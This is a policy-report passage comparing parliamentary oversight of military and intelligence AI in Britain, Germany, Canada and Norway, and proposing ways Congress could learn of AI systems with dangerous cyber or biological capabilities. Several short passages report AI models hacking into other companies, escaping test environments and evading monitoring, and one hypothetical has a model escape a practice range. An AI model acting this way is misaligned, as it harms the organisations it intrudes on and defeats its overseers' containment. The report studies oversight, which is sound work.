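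John Healey, British defense secretary until June 2026, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that he wanted to give it more information. He later faced complaints that the press and industry had heard about his plans before Parliament did. UK Defence Journal reported that he admitted the Ministry of Defence had "no established systematic procedure" for informing the people who should have had access. He then set up confidential briefings on major strategies for the opposition parties' defense leads. The briefings were an improvement, but a later minister could end them.

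### The Intelligence and Security Committee

Secret intelligence matters go to a separate body, the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and the two houses appoint them. The members elect their own chair. The prime minister cannot remove a member, because only the member's own house can vote to do so. In 2020 the committee chose Julian Lewis as chair over Boris Johnson's preferred candidate. Johnson expelled Lewis from the Conservative group in Parliament but could not remove him as chair.

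Members of the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee routinely see highly classified material, which the Official Secrets Act requires them to protect. The committee can require information from the organizations it oversees, including the MoD's Defence Intelligence and the National Cyber Force. It receives information about ongoing operations only if those organizations volunteer it, according to an Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) press notice. Ministers can veto the release of especially sensitive material.

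The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes how the committee clears its reports for publication. The agencies request deletions and must show what harm publishing each passage would do. If the committee rejects a request and an agency still fears serious damage, the agency's head must argue the case to the committee in person. The prime minister has the final say over material that would hinder the agencies' work. Three asterisks mark each deletion, so other MPs can see where text is missing and ask about it.

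#### The dispute over independence

The ISC's staff are civil servants employed by the Cabinet Office, even though the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. In 2013 the two sides agreed that the staff should move out of the Cabinet Office, but the staff never moved. The committee has since complained of "continued interference" in its office.

The committee also lost resources. In 2013 it had 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million. For 2024–25 the Cabinet Office cut these to nine posts and £1.425 million. Over the same period, three of the organizations that the committee oversees grew from roughly 650 staff to 1,578. Without counting the much larger spy agencies, there were about 43 staff to oversee per committee post in 2013 and 175 after the cuts.

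In 2025 Lord Beamish, chair of the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, warned that without more resources the committee would "not be able to keep its doors open", The Record reported. Prime Minister Keir Starmer met the committee that July, according to a parliamentary answer by Oppong-Asare (2025), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, and was the first prime minister to do so since December 2014. By April 2026 the Cabinet Office had agreed to the budget and staff the committee wanted, its minister Jarvis (2026) told MPs in *Intelligence and Security Committee*. But the two sides had not settled how to make the committee's office independent.

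The cuts affected the committee's expertise as well as its workload. The committee wrote that technological change required new kinds of specialists, whom it could not bring in with the posts it had. Its report for the two years to March 2025 lists no inquiry into AI. The closest is a study of cloud computing that began in 2021.

#### Systems that fall between the two committees

In a Commons exchange, Lewis (2023, *Defence*) insisted that oversight of defense intelligence belonged to the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) and not to the Defence Committee. That division works poorly for military AI. A single program might find vehicles in satellite images for analysts and also send the vehicles' coordinates to artillery units. The ISC could require Defence Intelligence to provide the program's error rates, but it has no authority over the artillery. The Defence Committee could question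 the army about the artillery without having any right to those error rates.

MPs might obtain technical information through a Humble Address, a formal demand for government papers. The Commons passed one on February 4, 2026, and gave the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) a part in deciding what should stay secret. The committee agreed on a process with the Cabinet Office. In March it examined a proposed redaction in one document and directed that it be made, according to the committee's *Press Notice* (2026). MPs could demand a targeting system's test results in the same way, and cleared colleagues would then judge the MoD's reasons for withholding any of them. Winning the vote would be difficult, since the government normally has a majority in the Commons.

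### Auditors and secret spending in Britain

The National Audit Office (NAO) audits the government on Parliament's behalf, much as GAO does for Congress. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons with a legal right to government documents and a ten-year term, which only a vote of both houses can cut short. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs, takes up many of the NAO's findings.

The National Audit Office has published much more about the cost of military equipment than about how well software works. It assessed the MoD's ten-year equipment plan every year from 2012 to 2023. In 2023, the MoD expected the plan to cost £16.9 billion more than its budget. When the office reviewed the MoD's 2021 digital strategy, it found that the strategy was strong but that the MoD had no complete plan for carrying it out, which resembles GAO's findings on DOD.

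A legal right to documents is of little use if auditors do not know what to ask for. According to Army Technology, the UK Ministry of Defence did not brief the National Audit Office about a leak of Afghans' personal data until a court lifted an order that kept the leak secret. Auditors could miss a serious AI failure in the same way.

Some secret UK spending has no parliamentary overseer. In April 2024 the Public Accounts Committee called for a new committee to examine sensitive programs outside the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit, and named nuclear weapons and the special forces as gaps, according to WiredGov's *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending* (2024). The Independent reported that the Ministry of Defence had resisted giving the Defence Committee more information about the special forces.

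Two years later the government agreed to seek a committee for the nuclear programs alone. UK Government's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026) described it as an outlet for the NAO's reports. The prime minister would appoint the members, who would meet only in private. According to a letter from the UK Government (2026), they would send their main findings to the prime minister and the defense secretary and publish one annual summary, whose text the government would have to agree to. A second letter, from Jarvis and Campbell (2026), ruled out sharing information with other committees but allowed the new one to appoint specialist advisers.

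This would let a few MPs see secret audits for the first time. But if those MPs found that a program was failing, they could tell only the ministers responsible for it, not the colleagues who vote on its budget. A committee on secret AI programs would have the same defect if it were set up this way.

### British inquiries into military AI

The UK Parliament's most thorough study of autonomous weapons came from a temporary House of Lords committee that sat in 2023. Its early sessions dealt with how to define such weapons and use them safely, according to Shephard Media's *How the UK is approaching the use of AI in weapon systems*. In December the committee urged the government to adopt a working definition, keep people in control of the weapons throughout their life, and ban AI from nuclear command systems.

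The UK government said in February 2024 that it would not adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. This makes it harder for MPs to question ministers. If an MP asks how many autonomous weapons the forces have, the Ministry of Defence can count a ship's missile defenses one year and leave them out the next.

A subcommittee of the Defence Committee began an inquiry in December 2023. It received 22 written submissions and heard from 11 witnesses: three outside experts, five company representatives, and a minister, an official and a general from the Ministry of Defence. After an election interrupted the work, the full committee published the results in January 2025.

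The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) found a "say-do gap" between ministers' speeches about AI and the few systems that had reached the forces. In June 2022 the MoD had given each part of the armed forces six months to respond to its AI strategy. Two and a half years later, only the army had published its own AI strategy. The navy had written a plan, and the MoD had written one for carrying out the whole strategy, but both kept their plans private, so MPs could not measure progress against them.

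Emma Lewell-Buck told the Commons that the subcommittee had decided not to take evidence on safety and reliability because the Lords had covered them (Parallel Parliament, *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). But the Lords had mostly considered rules and principles, and neither inquiry appears to have published the test results of any system. The choice of witnesses also mattered, because company representatives can explain why the MoD is slow to buy AI but have little reason to volunteer how often their products fail.

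The House of Commons Defence Committee published *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) in April 2025 and closed its inquiry that September. MPs have since relied partly on written questions, which ministers must answer in public. In November 2025, one MP asked how much of a promised £4 billion for autonomous systems the Ministry of Defence (MoD) would spend in the next Parliament. Pollard (2026) replied two months later, in *Autonomous Weapons*, that spending on uncrewed systems so far was more than £450 million. Another MP asked which projects the MoD was pursuing on land, at sea and in the air. Carns (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons*, named a few naval systems and said that more detail would come in a later investment plan.

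The House of Commons Defence Committee also continues to call in outside experts. Three spoke at its *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* (2026), and two of them had also given evidence to the AI inquiry. Outside experts can speak freely, but they can't tell MPs what classified tests found.

Ministers have given Parliament more precise information about civilian AI than about military AI. In September 2026, the minister for AI reported the government's AI Security Institute's measurements of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The MoD has reason to be more secretive, but it could publish comparable figures for office software without helping an enemy.

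### Germany's vote on large contracts

In Germany, the defense ministry needs approval from the budget committee of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, for contracts worth more than €25 million. The finance ministry submits each contract to the committee, which lists them on its public agenda. Party groups fill the committee in proportion to their size and can replace their own members. Like members of Congress, members of the Bundestag do not need a security clearance, but they must read the more secret papers in a protected room.

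When the committee approved Israel's Arrow missile defense system in October 2023, the ministry had already submitted 40 contracts that year, worth more than €26 billion, according to BMVg's *Haushaltsausschuss genehmigt Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*. Its members must also examine the rest of the federal budget, so they cannot study the technology in each contract closely.

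#### The 2026 drone purchase

On February 25, 2026, the committee considered Germany's first large order of loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. The army wanted them mainly for its brigade in Lithuania, according to Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement from Helsing and Stark Defence* (2026). Helsing advertises that its model, the HX-2, uses onboard AI to stay on target when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

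The Bundestag's Budget Committee approved first orders of €269 million each from Helsing and Stark Defence but cut the limit for the whole purchase from €4.3 billion to €2 billion (DroneXL, 2026). Each company can receive up to €1 billion before another vote is needed, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Großwald's *Signal No. 2 · Bundestag loitering-munition* (2026) described a stricter arrangement, in which the committee controls each further order. If Security.Table's account is right, each company could sell the army another €731 million of drones without another vote.

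The committee exercised real power by cutting the minister's plan, even though the minister's own governing parties hold a majority on it. It is unclear how much the members knew about the drones. The army had bought both models for trials in April 2025 and meant to finish evaluating them by the end of the year, according to Calibre Defence. Before the vote, the antimilitarist research group IMI (2026) noted that the public debate was about whether the drones worked as intended. The committee's conditions concerned money, and published accounts of them mention no required hit rate. The Greens also objected to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark, Großwald reported.

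Buying in installments could still give the committee technical information if members asked for it. Before approving the next order, they could ask how many drones from the first batch the army had fired in training and how many had hit their targets. They could also request separate figures for flights under jamming, when the army most needs onboard AI.

Members may lack even basic facts about a purchase they have the power to approve. When the ministry later proposed buying similar drones from Rheinmetall for about €300 million, it had not yet told members the price or number of the drones, according to a Spiegel report cited by junge Welt. Spiegel still expected the committee to approve the purchase.

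#### Investigations that a minority can start

Germany's constitution gives the Bundestag's defense committee the powers of a committee of inquiry, which can summon witnesses and obtain files. The committee must investigate a matter if a quarter of its members ask. In 2013 it used these powers to investigate Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone. The defense ministry had spent hundreds of millions of euros on the drone before canceling it because it was unlikely to get permission to fly in civilian airspace.

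The Bundestag also has a permanent office of technology assessment, like the one Congress closed in 1995. The office published a long study of autonomous weapons in 2020. Such studies explain the technology to members, but they cannot replace test data on the drones in a particular contract.

### Canada's parliamentarians and its review agency

Canada divides the work between politicians and experts. A 2017 act created the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, which has up to 11 members from both houses of Parliament, all with top secret clearances. The prime minister selects the members and their chair, and the government can remove them at any time. The act also removed the members' immunity for disclosing secrets in Parliament, which members of the US Congress still have.

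Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians has a legal right to information about national security and intelligence, apart from cabinet discussions, the identities of confidential sources and a few other categories. A minister can also refuse to give it operational details that would harm national security. The committee sends its reports to the prime minister, who can order it to remove sensitive passages and must then present the edited version to Parliament, so other members see only what the prime minister has cleared. The committee does not appear to have published a review of military AI.

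The second body, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), began work in July 2019. Its members are not sitting politicians. The government appoints them for up to five years on the prime minister's recommendation and can dismiss them only for cause, so they risk less by publishing an awkward finding. NSIRA can review the national security and intelligence work of any federal department, including National Defence, and it publishes its reports after removing secrets.

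On October 27, 2025, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) told ministers that it was starting a review of AI in national security and intelligence. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) cites its right to "full and timely access" to departments' information. The chair, Marie Deschamps, warned that the agency might ask for access to systems and carry out "independent inspections of some technical systems". GAO's October 2026 review of DOD's AI, by contrast, relied largely on a survey.

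The review by Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) covers how security agencies define, use and oversee AI, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Known uses include translation and the detection of malicious software. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) reported that the spy service also planned to try using AI to transcribe recordings. NSIRA listed the review as in progress in December 2025 and does not appear to have published its findings since.

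If the inspections go ahead, Canada could become one of the few countries where outside experts have examined secret AI systems and reported to parliament. But NSIRA has no general authority over weapons, so it could examine software that military intelligence uses to identify a ship, but probably not the software that guides a missile toward it. Government policy does little to fill this gap. Canada's June 2026 AI strategy does not address security or military matters, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026).

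### Norway's inspections

Norway's parliament, the Storting, set up the EOS Committee in 1996 to oversee the intelligence and security services. The Storting elects the committee's seven members for terms of up to five years. Serving members of parliament cannot sit on the committee, and the government cannot give it orders. Members and staff hold the highest security clearances.

The committee has a legal right to enter the services' premises and examine their archives and equipment. It inspects the main services several times a year. Its staff include technologists as well as lawyers, and they can search the services' computer systems themselves before an inspection. The staff then choose what to ask about, whereas in most of the other arrangements the agency under review chooses what to hand over.

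Suppose an AI program has flagged 20,000 messages as suspicious, and 2% of the flags rest on a serious error. An inspector who draws 500 flags at random from the program's log should find about ten errors. If the service picks the 500 for a briefing, they may contain none, even if nobody meant to deceive.

The committee's inspections are limited mainly to checking whether the services obeyed the law, especially in their treatment of individuals. It could object if an AI tool had searched Norwegians' data without authority, but if a lawful tool often misread satellite images, that would be a matter for the service's managers. The committee normally looks at completed work and does not approve operations in advance. Special restrictions also protect the intelligence service's most sensitive information, such as the identities of its sources.

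Norway's foreign intelligence service belongs to the armed forces, so the committee oversees some military AI. Weapons used by the rest of the armed forces are outside its remit. The committee's annual report to parliament is unclassified, and the committee does not appear to have reported error rates for any military system. If the committee believes parliament should know about something secret, it can tell parliament that the matter exists, and parliament decides whether to pursue it.

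### What Congress could copy

Some of these arrangements depend on a parliamentary system. British ministers sit in Parliament and must answer members' questions, while American cabinet secretaries are not members of Congress and can leave a letter unanswered for months. But British and Canadian governments usually control a majority in the elected chamber, so their own supporters decide most of what committees pursue. In the United States, an opposition party can win control of committees during a president's term, as Democrats have just done in the House.

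The United States would be particularly unwise to copy the prime minister's powers to choose the overseers and edit their reports. British and Canadian prime ministers can lose office if parliament turns against them, which gives parliament some control over how they use these powers. An American president would be much harder to restrain.

Congress also could not directly copy Germany's vote on contracts, because a law that let one committee block a contract would be an unconstitutional legislative veto. It could get a similar effect by funding a system in stages and requiring DOD to report test results 30 days before it signs each new contract. A committee that disliked the results could seek to cut the next year's funding, which would take a vote of both chambers.

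Congress could adopt inspections like Norway's without changing the separation of powers, because GAO already has a statutory right to DOD's records. Congress could extend that right to searching test servers and sampling a model's logs, and could tell the inspectors to measure performance as well as legality. It would also have to decide who receives the results, because Norway's inspectors are not legislators and their findings do not automatically reach the people who vote on budgets. American inspectors could brief the defense committees after each inspection.

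Germany's minority right would be the easiest to adopt because the House writes its own rules. When it adopts new rules in January 2027, it could let a quarter of the Armed Services Committee start an investigation with subpoena power. A majority might hesitate to give its opponents this right, but it would have the same right after losing an election.

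## Reporting AI systems with dangerous capabilities

Congress wrote most of its reporting rules for weapons that DOD plans, pays for and tests over several years. An AI system can acquire a dangerous capability without any of those steps. A dangerous capability is one that could cause mass harm, such as devising serious cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons.

Dangerous capabilities are often unintended. For example, a company may train a general-purpose model to write better software, and the model may also get better at finding flaws in other people's software. The second skill does not appear in any budget document because nobody paid for it separately. The first people to notice it may be a few engineers with access to an unreleased version, and DOD may learn of it only if they choose to report it.

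Annual reports are also too slow. The testing office's report covers the fiscal year that ends on September 30 and is due the following January 31. If testers measured a new ability on October 15, 2026, the report covering it would not be due until January 31, 2028, more than 15 months later.

### The White House's testing framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on AI and cybersecurity. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which companies could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not require anyone to tell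 Congress about the threshold, the test results or the framework.

Congress's own analysts could work only from the order's public text. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join.

By then the government was already intervening in releases. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively off the market until the company strengthened their security. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI then confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic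 later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models.

On August 4, White House staff discussed the framework with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies. Axios reported that day in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would get the details. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that Senate Democrats were complaining about unclear AI policy at the same time. The next day, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were criticizing an "ad-hoc" strategy.

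The White House framework for testing AI models stayed secret into the autumn. More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for its release, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). It was still unavailable on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). On October 6, two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

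Most legislators therefore seem to have learned about the framework from the published order and the press. It is not publicly known whether the White House showed the framework to any committee. The armed services or intelligence committees may have received it in a closed session, and the two senators would not necessarily have known. The defense committees had a good argument for seeing it, because the NSA is part of DOD and section 119a of Title 10 forbids the secretary of defense to limit their access to classified programs.

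The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that the framework has become a licensing system, voluntary in name only, that Congress never explicitly authorized. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. But the June export controls show that the government can keep a model off the market, so companies have a strong reason to volunteer. Congress cannot easily judge whether officials use this power well without knowing which models they delayed and what the tests found.

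In September, six AI companies signed another voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The audits could produce the kind of evidence committees need, but a voluntary accord gives Congress no legal right to the results.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

The second case began in private. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the administration since the summer. They told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether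 all three companies paused it.

The public learned on December 2 that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. The NSA gave this as its reason for urging organizations to replace older encryption faster, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

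In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not give the dates of the discoveries.

Neither the joint statement nor the press accounts mention Congress. Someone may have briefed the intelligence committees, the defense committees or a few leaders in secret, but there is no public evidence either way. The private talks began at least ten weeks before the NSA's warning, even if they started on the last day of summer. Congress was working on defense and appropriations bills during that time, and a committee that knew of the weaknesses could have added money to replace vulnerable encryption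 in military systems.

The law may not have required anyone to tell Congress. The duty to keep the intelligence committees informed covers intelligence activities. An NSA plan to exploit the weaknesses would very likely count, but a company's mathematical discovery does not, and the NSA's lawyers could argue that a request to stop research doesn't either.

VandeHei wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The public accounts still omit the most important technical fact, which is how much computing power they would need. The amount matters because a government might manage an attack that costs $10 billion, while a criminal gang could not. A committee could ask for an estimate in a closed session without asking how the attack works.

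VandeHei, who considers the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking", also reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency's decisions may all have been sensible, but if its overseers don't know about them, they cannot tell a sensible delay from an unnecessary one or notice a model that the agency should have stopped.

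### A research model with 40 users

A hypothetical example shows what the legal reporting duties don't cover. Suppose a DOD laboratory adapts a commercial model to run on a classified network, where 40 people with clearances can use it. In March 2027 the laboratory tests the model on 20 practice networks, and it breaks into 17 of them without human help. The previous version broke into three. DOD has not used the model in an operation or decided whether to deploy it, and funds the work from a large budget line for AI research.

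| Existing trigger | Would it produce a report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget request | Not on the new ability | The documents describe planned work and costs |
| New special access program, or similar program under section 119a | Only if DOD creates one for the model | The notice covers purpose and cost, and need not include test scores |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | No | The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities |
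| 48-hour cyber notices | No | DOD has carried out no operation and used no cyber weapon |
| Quarterly results of legal reviews | Only if lawyers have reviewed the model as a weapon | The results concern legality |
| Testing office's reports | No | A laboratory experiment is not a program on the oversight list |
| Section 1533 assessment | No | The model has fewer than 500 users and is still in research |
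| Section 1535 report on advanced AI | No | The report is due in January, before the test, and covers policy and forecasts |
| Duty to inform the intelligence committees | Possibly, if an intelligence agency runs the model | The duty covers intelligence activities |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | The order requires no report to Congress |

Congress is most likely to learn about an AI model with dangerous capabilities if DOD creates a new special access program for it, which would increase secrecy but require notice to the defense committees. Moving the model into an existing program probably would not require notice.

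The committees should also receive a report within 48 hours if an operator used the model as a weapon against a foreign network. If DOD deployed it to 500 people, the model could become subject to a section 1533 assessment. Neither event would make the model better at breaking into networks, yet its actual improvement, from three successes to 17, triggers no report or assessment.

GAO or the inspector general could examine the model, but only if they knew there was something to examine. One of the 40 users could tell them, though most people do not see a successful experiment as a reason for whistleblowing, and the users may be proud of the result.

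### Notice triggered by a test result

The most direct remedy is to base reporting on a model's measured ability. Congress could require DOD to notify the defense committees within seven days whenever a model it runs or tests passes a set score. If the cyber threshold were success on ten of 20 unfamiliar networks, the laboratory's result would lead to a notice in March 2027, regardless of the model's cost, classification or number of users.

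Along with the score, the notice should include which version of the model the laboratory tested, how many attempts the model had at each network, which tools it could use, who can now operate it and what prevents it from reaching a real network. A second notice could be due when a later version does much better, such as when a model that passed at ten of 20 reaches 19.

Congress could build part of the system on an existing process. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director already decides which models pass a cyber threshold, so a law could require the director to send the committees the threshold and each decision. This would take little extra work, but it would miss companies that do not participate. It could also miss the 40-user model, because the order's framework covers models that companies plan to release rather than versions that DOD adapts for itself.

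Biological abilities would need their own threshold and are harder to measure. Testers can watch a model break into a practice network, but they can't let it help someone make a dangerous virus to see whether the advice works. They have to use safer substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or work with harmless organisms. A notice would have to explain how closely the substitute resembles the real task.

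### California's rule on internal use

California already requires some reporting on unreleased models. Its law SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places the strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

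This differs usefully from DOD's rules because the duty does not depend on deployment or the number of users. If a large developer let 40 of its own engineers use a powerful model and assessed the catastrophic risk, it would have to send a summary even if it never released the model.

But the law probably wouldn't cover the DOD model. It applies to internal use by the developer but not by the customer, and it excludes risks from lawful activities of the federal government. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model has to act without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps 40 specialists attack a power grid under their close direction might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage the attack did.

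California's law requires large AI developers to send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the legislature. From 2027 the office must give the legislature an anonymized annual report on critical safety incidents, but that report need not cover the summaries. A federal version could keep the quarterly summaries but also require companies to send them to cleared committee staff. It should also require test results, because a company could comply with California's rule by summarizing a weak assessment.

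### Briefings, evaluators and incident records

Standing briefings would need less legislation, because a committee can request them now. Each month, officials could tell cleared staff the highest scores since the last meeting, which models they had delayed, and why. The committee would hear about the 40-user model by April. In the cryptography case, a monthly meeting in early autumn would probably have revealed the request to pause research. The agenda should be fixed, because officials who choose their own topics could spend the meeting describing useful applications and run out of time before reaching the 17 practice networks.

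A briefing relies on the people who run the program, so several groups and legislators want independent tests. In a September letter to the Senate, the AI policy group ARI (2026) and other organizations wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". They asked for mandatory, independent evaluations and more scrutiny of models before companies start using them internally.

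Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, made a related request in October. Their letter, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, called for more independent testing by the Commerce Department's center, the Energy Department's laboratories and qualified outside groups. The senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or did other unexpected things.

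Evaluators with both skill and independence are hard to find. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency technically able to probe the top models for dangerous behavior, but the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might value the 40-user model as a tool and understate the danger. The Commerce Department's center has no such mission, but officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

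A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Both senators were pressing for a vote in September, Solender wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The department is a plausible choice because the heads of its nuclear laboratories already send Congress assessments through cabinet secretaries, who must forward them "without change". A similar rule for AI evaluators would protect their findings from changes by officials who want to use a model.

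For the 40-user model, a law would also have to let the evaluators into DOD's laboratory. Suppose they bring 20 practice networks that the model has never seen, and it breaks into 11. The lower score suggests that some of the original 17 resembled networks in the model's training, and the laboratory's staff may not have realized this. The model would still exceed a threshold of ten, and the committees would have a more realistic estimate of its skill.

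The incident repository in the Senate's defense bill would record failures and near misses. A model that breaks into practice networks as intended would not belong there, but it would be included if it escaped the practice range and began scanning DOD's own network. Unless a test result also triggered notice to the committees, they might first learn about the model from that entry.

### Deeks's proposals

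Deeks has proposed a more general solution to the double black box of secrecy and opaque AI. As Patel summarizes it, Congress would pass a framework statute that structures and restricts the government's use of high-risk national security AI. Agencies would report on it much as they now report on covert action and risky cyber operations. Certain decisions would require notice to Congress, similar to the notice the 1973 War Powers Resolution requires within 48 hours after the president sends forces into hostilities. The statute would also keep AI out of nuclear command and control and create a joint congressional committee on AI.

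The statute's effect on the 40-user model would depend on when its reporting duties begin. Reports on covert action and cyber operations concern what the government does to others, and a War Powers report follows a decision to send troops, but the laboratory has done neither. If the statute applied only when DOD decided to use the model, Congress would know no more in March 2027 than it does under the existing cyber rules. The laboratory would have to report before anyone had proposed an operation if the statute instead classed a system as high-risk because of its measured ability.

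Patel raises a related problem with systems already in service. Deeks's notices are modeled on ones for separate, identifiable actions, but software that supports commanders may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. If it recommended 2,000 targets in a week, the committees would receive 2,000 notices, more than they could review. The statute could instead require notice of the first use, a large rise in errors, or a change that lets the software act without approval. Patel also asks whether members and staff could interpret the information, a question that applies to all these proposals.

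A joint committee could settle who receives the notice. At present, the 40-user model might fall under the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees, and each could assume that another was watching it. But the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had excellent access and came to promote the technology it oversaw. A joint committee on AI would need members who disagreed about how fast DOD should adopt the technology.

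Deeks also suggests an expert oversight board with access to secrets, possibly modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs from inside the executive branch. Such a board could employ the specialists that Congress lacks, but it could also be easy to disable. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the privacy board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. A board that reported directly to the committees, and whose staff could keep testing during vacancies, would be harder to disable.

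### Disclosure in tiers

Not everyone needs the same details. Congress could divide the information about the 40-user model by what each group has to decide.

| Recipient | Information |
|---|---|
| Leaders of the defense and intelligence committees, and their cleared specialists | Full test report, without working attack code |
| Other members of those committees | Score, number of users, safeguards and plans for deployment |
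| All other members of Congress | The fact that a DOD research model has passed the cyber threshold |
| The public | Yearly count of models above each threshold |

A member outside the defense committees could then ask whether the laboratory's budget includes enough for security, even without knowing which networks the model can break into. The specialists could check the test. This arrangement differs from a waived special access program mainly in that the leaders would have expert help and other members would at least know there was something to ask about.

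In 2024 President Biden ordered agencies to list national security AI with a high impact on rights and safety. Patel suggested that Congress could require the agencies to publish unclassified summaries of those lists. A yearly count would reveal less than a summary, but it could still show, for example, that the number of models above the cyber threshold had risen from two to nine.

### Objections to wider reporting

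The risk of leaks is a serious objection to reporting dangerous capabilities. A rival who learns only that a weakness exists knows it is worth looking for. Such news can also move markets. Caputo and colleagues reported that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared during the first week of December. A legislator with early notice could have been tempted to trade on it. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

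The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. If only the 40 users know, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. Telling 12 committee leaders raises it to 41%, and telling all 535 members of Congress raises it to more than 99%. These figures are invented, and real people are not equally discreet, but the calculation supports giving the details to a small group and very little to everyone else. Committees also don't need the most dangerous material. A hacker would need the methods, which a score such as "seventeen of 20" doesn't reveal.

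Companies might also tell the government less if they expected Congress to find out. Executive Order 14409 promises them confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, but it is not publicly known whether those terms restrict what agencies can share with committees. The risk of companies withholding information is a stronger argument against a voluntary system than against reporting to Congress. If the law required companies to send the notice to the committees and the NSA at the same time, they could not legally avoid congressional scrutiny by withholding it.

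Delay is a weaker objection if the law requires notice rather than permission. The laboratory could continue its work while the committees read, and a short form based on an existing test report might take an afternoon to complete. A waiting period would do more harm. If the model had just found a flaw that an enemy was already exploiting, a 30-day pause could leave American networks exposed. Congress could require waiting periods only before deployment, with an emergency exception that requires notice within days.

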